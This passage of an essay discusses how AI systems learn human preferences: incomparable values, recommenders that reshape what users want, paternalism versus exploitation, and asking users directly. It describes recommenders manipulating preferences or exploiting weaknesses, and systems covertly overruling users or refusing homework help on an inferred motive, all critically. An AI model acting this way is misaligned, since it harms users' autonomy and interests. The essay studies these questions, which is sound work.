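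A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a single number, so one must be higher or the two must be equal. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly better salary abroad would decide the choice, but it may not for someone who can't weigh freedom against security. If such people split evenly, a noisy-rationality system would infer equal rewards and wrongly predict that a modest improvement to one option would lead more of them to choose it.

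They propose to model a decision in three steps:

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges each option separately by each value that matters to them.
2. **Commensurate.** They weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can, in a way that depends on the situation, and may leave some options unranked.
3. **Decide.** They act on whatever ranking results.

The late-night viewer might value rest, enjoyment and keeping a promise to themselves. At eight o'clock they give more weight to rest, and at eleven to enjoyment. On this account, neither weighting has to be a distortion of the other, so there may be no single reward for the system to recover.

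A system could still be useful if it kept track of which comparisons remain unsettled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention representing an option's value by a range instead of a single number. Suppose that, for this viewer, sleep is worth between 3 and 6, another episode between 4 and 5, and an hour of celebrity clips between 1 and 2. The system could safely rank sleep and the episode above the clips, but because their own ranges overlap, it should leave the choice between those two to the viewer.

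It is hard to know how often values are truly incomparable. Someone who hesitates over emigrating may only need more information or time, and an observer couldn't distinguish this from hesitation between incomparable values. Machine learning researchers have rarely considered the problem. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

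### Preferences that change through contact with AI

All the standards so far also assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems help form the preferences they are supposed to serve. In one of their examples, a weekend of YouTube recommendations turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They also cite psychological research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference was initially weak. A recommendation could therefore create the preference it later seems to have predicted.

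When a recommendation system changes what someone prefers, it is harder to say whether it has served them well. Suppose a viewer values a film at 5 and an evening of short clips at 3. After a month of recommendations full of clips, they value films at 3 and clips at 6. Replacing a film with clips makes the evening worse by 2 under their original preferences, but better by 3 under their new ones. An objective that maximises satisfaction at the end of the month rewards the system for causing this change, whether or not the viewer would have wanted it.

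Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge a system by how it influences preferences over time. They say that changes should be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and that the person should endorse them on reflection. These aims are reasonable, but the last one brings back the conflict between the two selves. The viewer who now loves clips may sincerely endorse a change that would have appalled them a month ago. The paper offers a framework but no experiment of its own, so it doesn't show how large such effects are or how to measure them.

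Preventing all influence isn't realistic, since a good teacher or a good film also changes what people want. A designer could at least avoid rewarding a system for making people easier to satisfy. For example, the designer could ask users what they want before they start using a recommender, then check its later effects against those answers as well as their new preferences. If the two disagreed sharply, someone should look at what the system had been recommending.

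### Overruling people or exploiting them

A system that assumes every choice reflects what a person wants risks exploiting people's weaknesses, even if nobody intends it to. In the two-selves model, a platform that gives users more of what keeps them watching ends up giving them no benefit. The risk grows as the system gets better at searching. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a party host who could engineer potato chips to maximise how many each guest eats.

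A system that overrules choices risks paternalism, and its errors may be harder to notice. If it stops the videos at eleven every night, it collects no data on whether the viewer would have been glad to stay up. The viewer may also not know that it has intervened. And when one company sets the standard for millions of users, it applies its own view of a good evening to all of them.

Infante and colleagues contrast nudging with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent is openly paternalistic, because the child's wish is a real desire for a real pleasure, not an error. By contrast, a company that calls an adult's late-night viewing a mistake can present its own judgement as the viewer's.

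It also matters how a system intervenes. Hausman and Brynn Welch, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish rational persuasion from steering people by using flaws in their decision-making. A message at eleven reminding the viewer of their plan is persuasion. Quietly recommending duller videos after eleven might get them to bed more reliably, but it takes the decision away from them. Agreed standards for the system's role could specify which of these methods an assistant may use.

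Exploitation seems the greater danger when a system continually adapts to hold someone's attention, because it can find weaknesses that nobody knew about. If the person understands the facts and the designer merely disagrees about what matters, paternalism is the greater danger. When someone can't make informed choices, for example because of severe dementia, someone else has to decide. Bernheim and Rangel suggest basing such decisions on what otherwise similar people choose when their judgement is sound.

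### Asking the person

A middle course is to ask people what they want from a system. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested this by interviewing users about their social media and building feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed to a baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time (p = 0.004). Another group, who specified what they wanted through a structured manual process, preferred the new feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time. So asking can help, but a lot depends on how the system asks.

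Sometimes people can't say what they want. Morewedge and colleagues point out that people often know which option they like without knowing why. They conclude that stated preferences can't fully replace behaviour and suggest combining the two.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, try to fill the gap by inferring people's motives. Their system groups observations of what someone does on a computer and looks for reasons that could connect them. For example, it might infer that a student who has a chatbot do the homework wants to learn the subject but has too many commitments. In a test with 12 people, an assistant that used these inferences met their underlying needs better than one that didn't (p = 0.01), and was just as useful for the immediate task.

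That is promising, but the test was small and covered as little as four days of each person's computer use. In a separate evaluation, the system's conclusions scored much higher for depth than those of an existing method, but slightly lower for accuracy (an average of 1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3). A plausible story about someone's motives can be wrong, and the person may come to believe it. It would be safer for the assistant to show the student its conclusion and ask about it than to start refusing to help with homework.

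The wording of a question also affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite a well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. They conclude that asking about a preference influences it. Timing matters too, since the viewer would answer differently at eight and at eleven.

A practical compromise is to let the viewer set a limit at eight o'clock and decide then how hard it should be to lift at eleven. One person might want a reminder, and another might want the app to lock until morning. This doesn't show which of the viewer's two choices is right, for the reason Bernheim and Rangel give. But it lets the viewer, rather than the designer, decide which one the system enforces, and change the setting after trying it for a few weeks.
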